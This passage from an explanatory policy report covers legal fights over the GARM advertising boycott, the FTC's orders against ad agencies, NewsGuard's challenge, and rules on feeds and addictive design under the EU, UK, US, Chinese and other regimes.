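Boyle dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, so X cannot amend and refile them. The claims against Ørsted and some companies' foreign entities failed for lack of jurisdiction, so X could in theory bring those elsewhere. Boyle also dismissed a similar suit over GARM by the video site Rumble because the case had nothing to do with Texas, as JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reports. Boyle did not rule on the merits of that suit.

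X had lost in court before it and the federation settled on 29 July 2026. In a joint statement, the federation affirmed its commitment to freedom of speech and said it would not revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X therefore kept the practical result it wanted.

### The appeal against ten advertisers

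X is still trying to revive its dismissed claims against advertisers in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In August the US Justice Department supported X's appeal over ten of them, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). In November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands asked the court to uphold the dismissal. They argued that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

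X's best legal argument is that buyers can harm a seller without any help from the seller's rivals. Yun (2026) makes this argument in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, citing Supreme Court decisions that include one about dentists who had agreed not to give insurers the X-rays they asked for. Similarly, if all the supermarkets in a region agreed not to buy milk from a farmer until she cut her price, their agreement would replace competition among buyers and harm her directly, even though no other farmer was involved.

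The comparison is imperfect because the supermarkets want the same milk for less money, while the advertisers, according to X, objected to its moderation. Customers normally discipline a seller by refusing a product that has become worse. The harder question is whether they may agree among themselves to refuse it.

The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, filed a brief supporting neither side. *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* argues that Boyle merged two separate questions, whether X suffered an antitrust injury and whether the boycott harmed competition at all. On the first, the institute thinks a court should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether X's loss came from the part that reduced competition. It thinks X did allege an antitrust injury under that test, but it takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition.

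Even if the Fifth Circuit adopts this reasoning, X could lose because the judges could find that it had not plausibly alleged harm to competition. If they revive the case, X would still have to prove that the advertisers made an agreement, but the ruling would expose them to years of further litigation.

### The government's case against the agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has pursued the agencies on a different legal theory. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states (Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and West Virginia) sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. PPC Land gives a detailed account of the complaint.

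The FTC alleges that before 2018 the six largest agency groups competed to offer advertisers better and cheaper ways of avoiding unsuitable content. In April 2018 they formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their American trade association, and in September the bureau issued a common "brand safety floor". They later brought the standard into GARM. According to the complaint, an official of the trade association said that agencies "have to put competition aside", and GARM's leader quoted the film *Fight Club* to warn the group about secrecy.

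The alleged harm falls on advertisers. Without a shared floor, an agency might offer a client a tailored list that kept out scams but allowed political opinion, giving the client more places to advertise at lower prices. If every large agency uses the same floor, none has much reason to develop such a list, and a client that dislikes the floor has few other agencies to turn to. The six groups handled about $81 billion, or 52%, of the $155 billion that agencies and others billed for US media in 2023.

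The complaint also describes harm to publishers. It alleges that GARM's leader wanted the definition of misinformation to cover "willfully misleading" material, with the conservative site Breitbart as an example, and that GARM adopted the change. IPG allegedly told rival agencies that it used ratings from NewsGuard, which scores news sites for reliability, to avoid sites with failing grades.

WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled on the day the FTC sued, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, as Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reported. The district court has since approved the FTC's orders against all three, and against Havas, which settled later in 2026. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in September 2025 as a condition of their $13.5 billion merger, also without admitting that they had broken the law. Orders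 now bind all of the original six, but no court has tried the allegations.

The vote to bring each of the 2026 cases was one to none, with the commission's other member recused.

### Why the two theories differ

X and the FTC both object to GARM, but X accuses advertisers of conspiring, while the FTC says the agencies deprived those same advertisers, their customers, of choice.

| | X's lawsuit | The FTC's case |
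|---|---|---|
| Defendants | The advertisers' federation and individual advertisers | Advertising agencies |
| Alleged agreement | To stop buying ads on one platform | To use common brand safety standards |
| Alleged victim | X, which lost customers | Advertisers, which lost competing tools |
| Outcome so far | Dismissed, with an appeal pending against ten advertisers | Consent orders without a trial |

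Boyle's ruling therefore doesn't refute the FTC's case. Under the opinion, the test is whether consumers have suffered, and the FTC claims that they have, since advertisers are the agencies' consumers. The FTC also doesn't have to show that it suffered an antitrust injury, because that requirement applies to private plaintiffs.

A trial could still have exposed weaknesses in the FTC's theory. Advertisers' own federation set up GARM, which makes it awkward to call them victims of its standards. Industries often agree on common standards, and US courts usually weigh the savings from them against the loss of competition. Agencies could still compete on everything above the floor. The verification firms that Smith and colleagues compared often disagreed about the same news article, so a shared framework evidently did not make ratings uniform. In support of its theory, the FTC has emails in which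 agencies discussed their standards with rivals, and the head of the agencies' trade association acknowledged in 2021 that narrowing the choice of sites reduced advertisers' reach and hurt publishers.

The remedy also goes further than the theory that the harm came from agreements among rivals, which a ban on those agreements would cure. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Omnicom also restricts what Omnicom does by itself. The company may not steer clients' money according to political or ideological viewpoints, including views on whether news reporting is true. It also may not steer money according to a third party's journalistic standards or a publisher's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Fraudulent content is exempt, and the order lasts ten years.

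Omnicom may apply such criteria when a particular client expressly tells it to. It may not offer that client's list to other clients, and it must report each year how often publishers appear on clients' lists because of political ideology. The FTC (2025) presents the exception as a way to leave these choices to advertisers.

Public Knowledge (2025), a digital rights group, objects that this shifts the work of brand safety onto each advertiser, and that the yearly reports may expose Omnicom's clients to political attacks by the FTC. The shift could be expensive for smaller companies. If reviewing a few thousand news sites costs $40,000, an agency that spreads one review over 100 clients can charge each of them $400. If each client commissioned its own review, they would pay $4 million in total. Clients can spend less by hiring a ratings company themselves, but only if they know they need one.

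### NewsGuard's First Amendment challenge

NewsGuard says the FTC is using antitrust powers to punish its journalism. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman the following year, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of the company's ratings, methods and communications since its founding in 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before it objected, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

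NewsGuard sued in February 2026, with lawyers from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) accuses Ferguson of trying to impose a government view of "speech nirvana", a phrase from a 2024 Supreme Court opinion. NewsGuard asked the court to block the demand for records and the part of the Omnicom order that restricts the use of its ratings. It says that it applies the same published, apolitical criteria to every site and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores.

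In April the FTC withdrew its demand, saying that the settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had resolved the matter. Those settlements made things worse for NewsGuard, because three more of its potential customers now had similar restrictions. Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused a preliminary injunction, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. NewsGuard may ask again. The ruling did not decide whether the FTC had violated the First Amendment.

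NewsGuard appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026, as MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reported. The judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the merger order had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No decision had been reported by early December.

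Media Matters did better than NewsGuard with a similar claim. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand for its records and treated the demand as retaliation for protected speech, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. The FTC appealed, then settled in May 2026. It withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a comparable one, according to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters for America*. NewsGuard's harm is harder to demonstrate because its remaining complaint concerns its customers' contracts.

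The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* raises the unresolved question of when the First Amendment prevents government agencies from helping to suppress partly ideological ad boycotts. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. In 1990 it refused the same protection to lawyers who jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases to raise their pay. Advertisers who boycott a platform over hateful content fall somewhere between these cases, since they may object on principle and also want to protect their sales.

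### What an advertiser may still do alone

None of the FTC's orders binds advertisers, and Section 1 forbids only agreements, so it does not cover a company that acts alone. Such a company can stop buying ads on a platform because of the platform's content, its owner's politics or its poor results. It can keep its own blocklist, hire NewsGuard or a competing service, and direct its agency to apply the ratings. The company is safest if it puts the instruction and its reasons in writing, so that a court can see who made the decision.

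Antitrust risk begins when a company discusses its decision with competitors. A company can lawfully pause its advertising after reading that a rival has done so. Promising to pause if the rival does is an agreement, and so is deciding with other members of a trade body to avoid a platform. Joining a public campaign such as Stop Hate for Profit is less clear, because the members pledge to do the same thing at the same time, but at the urging of outside groups. Companies that act lawfully can still face long litigation. The ten advertisers in X's appeal won in the district court and were still paying legal fees more than two years after the suit began.

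An agency can more safely refuse to place ads beside harmful drama than beside misinformation, because the Omnicom order bans criteria concerning viewpoints, journalistic standards and diversity. An agency under that order could apparently offer every client a filter against humiliation videos on its own initiative, as long as the filter was not a disguised political test. It could not safely agree with the other large agencies on a definition of such videos, so each would need its own, and platforms would again face many different requests.

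A sponsor has the most freedom because it chooses which creator represents it. Its contract can list the conduct it will not pay for, including cruelty that platform rules allow. Before renewing, it can also ask the people who appear in the videos how the creator treated them.

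## The case for regulation and the rules now in force

A sponsor can refuse to pay a cruel creator but cannot stop a platform from promoting the videos, and advertisers who press a platform together now risk years of litigation. A government can set rules for every large platform at once. Economists usually want evidence of a market failure before they support regulation. A market failure occurs when people acting freely in their own interests leave themselves or others worse off than necessary. Supporters of regulating feeds point to several such failures, but the evidence for them is uneven.

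### Where the market may fail

The person a clip humiliates takes no part in the transactions that pay for it. Suppose a clip earns the platform and the creator $1,000, gives viewers enjoyment worth $500, and costs its target $4,000 in distress and lost work. The platform, creator and viewers all gain, yet the net result is a loss of $2,500. The target may be able to sue for harassment or defamation, but if only one target in 20 sues and wins full compensation, the makers of such clips pay an average of $200 for every $4,000 of harm.

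Harm to the people targeted is the best argument for intervention, because filters for viewers and placement controls for advertisers do nothing to protect them. It supports rules that protect identifiable people from degradation more strongly than rules against hostility in general, whose effects on the public are smaller and harder to measure. In the ranking experiments, reducing hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

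Hidden ranking rules are a separate problem because they give companies little reason to compete on ranking. Users can't choose the platform that ranks posts better if they can't see how any of them does it. But X has published its ranking weights since August 2026, and few users will compare formulas. Disclosure is more useful to researchers, regulators and creators, who can act on what they learn.

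One argument for regulation is that habit leads people to use feeds more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of their roughly 2,000 American participants an app for setting daily limits on their phone use. The limits cut use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. From this and other tests, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes of every hour people spend on it.

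ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe books and television. It is right about the diagnosis, but the 31% estimate doesn't depend on a diagnosis, because it compares people's behaviour with their own wishes. The estimate's larger weakness for ranking policy is that it concerns time spent, not content. A feed of cooking videos can be as hard to stop scrolling as a feed of arguments, so rules against compulsive use may leave the content unchanged.

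Children have less self-control than adults, and few people think a ten-year-old's clicks show what is good for the child. The evidence of harm is still disputed. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Social media could still seriously harm a few of them. If it lowered the well-being of 2% of teenagers by one standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which most studies would miss.

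The last argument is that users have nowhere better to go. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if their fellow students stayed, but they would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many seem to use the app mainly because others do, a problem that an individual cannot fix by switching.

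The case for regulating feeds is separate from the question of monopoly. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta holds an illegal monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for users' time. More competition would not necessarily improve feeds, since in Madio and Quinn's model it can weaken moderation.

### What regulation could make worse

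An official with the power to make platforms show harmful drama less often could use the same power against footage of a protest. The size of this danger depends on the rule. A limit on autoplay gives officials little influence over opinion because it applies to every video alike. They have much more influence under a duty to reduce harm to "civic discourse", because someone has to decide which speech does the harm.

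Fines can also push platforms towards removing innocent posts. In the earlier example, a company sets its removal threshold at 90% because it considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss. If the prospect of a fine makes each miss three times as bad for the company, a wrongful removal becomes only three times as bad as a miss, and the threshold falls to 75%. A right of appeal helps only people who notice the mistake and contest it.

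Compliance costs may favour the largest companies. If audits and risk assessments cost $5 million a year, they cost 5 cents per user on a platform with 100 million users and $5 per user on one with a million. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but the worst material often goes to small platforms.

Regulators also need to know whether a rule worked. Meta attributed one large rise in the measured amount of violent content on Facebook mostly to new training for the reviewers who label samples. A regulator relying on those figures could have fined the company for a rise caused by more careful measurement.

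### How the tools would change a feed

The table compares the main tools by their likely effect on a lawful clip of two creators feuding.

| Tool | What changes in the feed | Effect on the feud clip |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ranking rules | Nothing directly | Same rank |
| Option of a non-profiled feed | The order, for users who choose it | Followers of the creators may still see it |
| Duty to assess and reduce risks | Weights, filters or limits on repetition, for everyone | Lower rank if the company or regulator finds a serious risk |
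| Off switch for addictive features | Autoplay or endless scrolling stops | Same rank, but fewer people may reach it |
| No personalised feed for minors | The order, for every child by default | Children see it mainly if they follow the creators |
| Liability for harmful design | Whichever features companies expect to lose lawsuits over | Probably none, unless courts count ranking as design |
| Ban on a type of content | Posts disappear | The platform removes it if the ban covers it |

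### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms can design their own ranking, but they must explain it, offer an alternative and deal with its risks.

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't require them to disclose the weights. In the invented example of the tutorial and the feud clip, the tutorial ranks first if a comment is worth 2 points and the feud clip ranks first if it is worth 15, but in both cases the company could truthfully say that comments count more than likes.

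Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling. A company can weaken this requirement by making that version hard to find or keep. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling directly and to stop switching them back to the profiled one.

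Article 17 requires a platform to notify a creator and give reasons when it demotes a post or cuts the creator's pay because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The creator can then appeal. The requirement doesn't cover posts that rank low only because a model predicts little engagement.

The duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) most likely to change a feed are in Articles 34 and 35. The largest platforms must assess each year how their services, including their recommender systems, contribute to systemic risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. These risks include illegal content, harm to minors, serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and damage to fundamental rights such as human dignity. A feed that promoted humiliation could therefore pose a systemic risk under the DSA even if each clip were lawful.

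The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has taken several steps in the past year:

| Date | Company | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading blue checkmarks, the ad archive and researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
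| July 2026 | Meta | Similar features on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos | Preliminary finding |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is an accusation supported by evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam ads, explains that the company may inspect the file and reply before any decision, and that a fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The only fine in the table is X's, which was unrelated to ranking. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July.

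The February case against TikTok is about design. The Commission thought that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a 6% fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and change its recommender system. The Commission judged TikTok's existing time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them.

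Five months later the Commission made similar accusations against Meta, as NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026) reported on 10 July. The accusations cover personalised recommendations, scrolling, autoplay and notifications on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

The November finding on TikTok deals most directly with ranking. The For You feed recommends more of the type of content a user interacts with, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can harm people when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).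 TikTok dismissed the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

TikTok already has software meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk report and found that it does not disclose how much repetition the software allows. The limit makes a large difference. If a user watches 100 videos a day and the algorithm would otherwise make 40 of them about sadness, a limit of one in five would cut that to 20, and a limit of one in 20 would cut it to five.

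TikTok based its "Medium" rating of the remaining risk partly on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But Isola points out that the software against repetition deals with videos that TikTok allows, so removals don't show whether it works. She also notes that TikTok measures its user-facing tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effect.

The Commission accepts that a sequence of individually permitted videos can do harm, and that reasoning could extend to harmful drama. But its cases on feeds concern compulsive use, mental health and body image, and focus mainly on harm to the viewer. It has not yet tested whether a platform must protect the people who appear in the videos.

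The clearest change to a product so far came before these cases. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded TikTok Lite users for watching and liking videos. This removed an incentive to watch, but the Commission did not measure any effect on what people saw.

The best evidence that a law can change content comes from Germany's 2017 rules on illegal posts, which allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms. Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that tweets about refugees by followers of the far-right party AfD became less hateful afterwards. Anti-refugee crimes also fell slightly more in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The law required platforms to remove illegal posts, so the study provides little evidence about rules on the ranking of lawful ones.

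### Two EU proposals on addictive design

The Commission has proposed two further laws since September. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover every business that sells to consumers in the EU. Services would have to let adults switch off features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee encouraging it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Examples include autoplay, infinite scrolling and rewards for using an app many days in a row.

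The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could therefore apply to practices that keep people scrolling even if they buy nothing. Sponsors would also have a new duty to ensure that the creators they pay label each promotion as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration".

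The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises that decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She expects the switches for these features to become as tiresome as cookie banners, and notes that 58% of consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred features to be opt-in. People who answer consultations are rarely typical, but defaults matter because few users change them.

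An off switch for autoplay would not change the order of posts, even if many people used it. The feud clip would still be at the top of a user's feed, though they might stop before reaching the next one. The Commission estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including lost time, but that figure does not measure the quality of what they watch.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. At the time of the blog's analysis in November, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position.

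The other proposal, the KIDS Act, is stricter because it would apply to minors by default. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that it would bar social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. These include rewards for posting or livestreaming, so the Act could restrict some of the payments that encourage young creators to provoke. Children under 13 generally could not hold accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 would need a limited, parent-supervised account. Companies would have to apply the protections to anyone they had not established to be over 18, so adults would face more age checks.

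### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has fewer rules about ranking for adults than the DSA but more specific ones for children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to assess how their algorithms expose children to harmful content. Under Ofcom's code of practice, services with riskier recommender systems should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. These services should also exclude a second group of material or make it much less prominent, and let children say what they don't want to see.

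That second group covers some harmful drama directly because it includes bullying content. Under the Act, this can mean content aimed at a person that is humiliating or degrading, or that forms part of a campaign of mistreatment. A clip in which a creator degrades a named rival should therefore rank low in a child's feed. The definition depends on what the content does to its target, which a toxicity score does not measure.

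The Act protects adults much less. The government dropped a planned duty on "legal but harmful" content for adults in 2022, after critics warned that it would lead to censorship. The Act instead requires the largest services to offer adults tools for seeing less of certain material, such as abuse based on race, religion, sex or disability. This duty doesn't cover humiliation unrelated to the listed characteristics. The largest services must also take account of free expression when they moderate journalism or content of democratic importance.

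Ofcom's early fines went mostly to pornography sites and small forums, over age checks or unanswered requests for information. These fines don't show whether the code has changed what children see in the feeds of large platforms. Measuring that would require sampling children's feeds before and after the code took effect, because a count of removed posts would miss posts that platforms only ranked lower.

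### Ranking as speech in the United States

American law restricts this kind of regulation more tightly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority opinion, by Justice Elena Kagan, concluded that Facebook and YouTube engage in protected expression when they compile their main feeds under their own content standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views.

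A law requiring platforms to demote lawful feuds would probably face the same objection. But the Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. So a platform that demotes cruelty has a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks purely by predicted engagement. Most large feeds combine content standards with engagement ranking, which makes it hard to predict how courts will treat them.

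Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed in a video can therefore sue its creator but usually not the platform, even if the platform's software recommended the video to millions. A separate clause protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that it did. In 2024 the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, allowed a suit over a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if choosing posts is the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not apply, because it protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in a case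 about Facebook's algorithm.

The Third Circuit's reasoning would make platforms choose between their two best defences, but it would help few people targeted by lawful drama. Anyone who sues must still show a legal wrong, and mockery without falsehood, threats or invasion of privacy often isn't one. If courts removed the platforms' immunity, platforms might demote risky accusations in general, including true accounts of abuse.

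### State laws on "addictive feeds"

Some states have tried to regulate personalisation without mentioning content. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term broadly means a feed that recommends or orders posts using information about the user or their device. Children could still search for posts and see those from accounts they follow in chronological order. The duties begin 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025.

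California passed a similar law in 2024. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block its central restriction on feeds, reasoning that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how each platform's feed works. The court did block a provision on hiding like counts.

These laws apply regardless of what posts contain, which avoids the hardest First Amendment objection but does little for content quality. A child who follows the two feuding creators would still see every clip, and in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, users saw more content from untrustworthy sources when posts appeared in chronological order. The likely benefits are less time online and fewer recommended posts from strangers. Companies that must check ages also have to collect more information about all their users.

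Disclosure laws have had mixed results. Minnesota requires platforms to explain how they assess users' views of content quality and how they use those views in ranking, which comes close to requiring them to disclose how much weight they give users' stated preferences. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and harassment. It concluded that the law probably compelled companies to speak on controversial subjects. A disclosure law is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers how a ranking formula works rather than what a company considers hateful.

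### The 2026 trials over product design

Lawyers suing on behalf of young users have tried to get around Section 230 by treating the app as a defective product. They argue that a company designs its own scrolling, autoplay and notifications, regardless of who made the videos.

The first such case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court papers as K.G.M., had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed the apps for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. It added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

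A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about the safety of its apps and endangering children. A judge was to decide on the state's demand for changes to the apps. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one against YouTube.

Meta's $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals about nine minutes of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but thousands of similar claims were pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta, it would owe $8.4 billion, or 13% of that quarter's revenue. That would give it a reason to change its apps even without a new law.

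On appeal, the main issue is whether courts can separate the design of a feed from the posts in it. The companies argue that endless scrolling has no effect without videos to scroll through. The Los Angeles judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content of what K.G.M. saw. That instruction helps protect the verdict from a Section 230 challenge, but it also limits the verdict's reach, because a company could satisfy the jury's complaint by removing autoplay while still showing users humiliating posts.

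### China's campaign against negative emotion

China regulates the emotional tone of posts directly. In September 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced a two-month campaign against content that maliciously stirs up negative emotion. It told social media, short-video and livestreaming platforms to examine their trending lists, recommendations and comments. The campaign targeted posts that set groups against one another, spread panic, encourage online hostility or exaggerate pessimism.

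The campaign is well suited to rage bait and staged feuds between fan groups. But its pessimism category also covers claims that hard work or study is pointless, which may be sincere complaints about the economy. A regulator that can remove a creator for spreading gloom can keep discussion of unemployment out of the feed. The campaign therefore shows why critics elsewhere distrust rules on emotional tone, even when many users share the stated aim.

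China has also regulated algorithms since March 2022. Platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. The opt-out rule resembles Article 38 of the DSA, but Chinese platforms must also promote "mainstream values".

Chinese regulators usually report the results of such campaigns as numbers of accounts punished and posts removed, which measure enforcement. Without independent samples of what users saw, nobody can tell whether the share of hostile content fell or the people posting it learned to avoid banned words.

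### Laws on humiliation streams

Other countries have made it a crime to broadcast abuse, the most serious form of harmful drama. France treats anyone who knowingly films certain violent attacks as an accomplice. Distributing the footage is punishable by up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, with exceptions for professional journalism and for recording evidence. Parliament created the offence in 2007, when teenagers were filming assaults on their phones.

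Russia passed a law against "trash streams" in August 2024. It bans posting images of unlawful acts out of hooliganism, greed or other base motives if they offend human dignity and show clear disrespect for society. Courts can also impose a harsher sentence when an offender publicly displays a crime. The French offence depends on identifiable violence, whereas Russia's "disrespect for society" test leaves much more to the authorities' judgement. Polish politicians have debated a similar offence for "patostreaming", the Polish name for broadcasts of violence, drunkenness and abuse.

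Consent is the hardest issue for these laws. The court in Nice acquitted the two streamers on one charge because Raphael Graven had said he consented, but French law doesn't always treat consent as decisive. In 1995 the country's highest administrative court let a mayor ban a "dwarf-throwing" contest as an affront to human dignity, although the performer wanted to continue. A rule based on dignity protects people who consent because of poverty or pressure, but it also overrides the choices of adults who know what they are agreeing to.

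Graven's case suggests that enforcing existing law can matter more than creating a new offence. France outlawed filming violent attacks 18 years before he died, yet the scenes on his channel continued for months. The Commission had not designated Kick as a very large platform, so the DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks did not apply to it.
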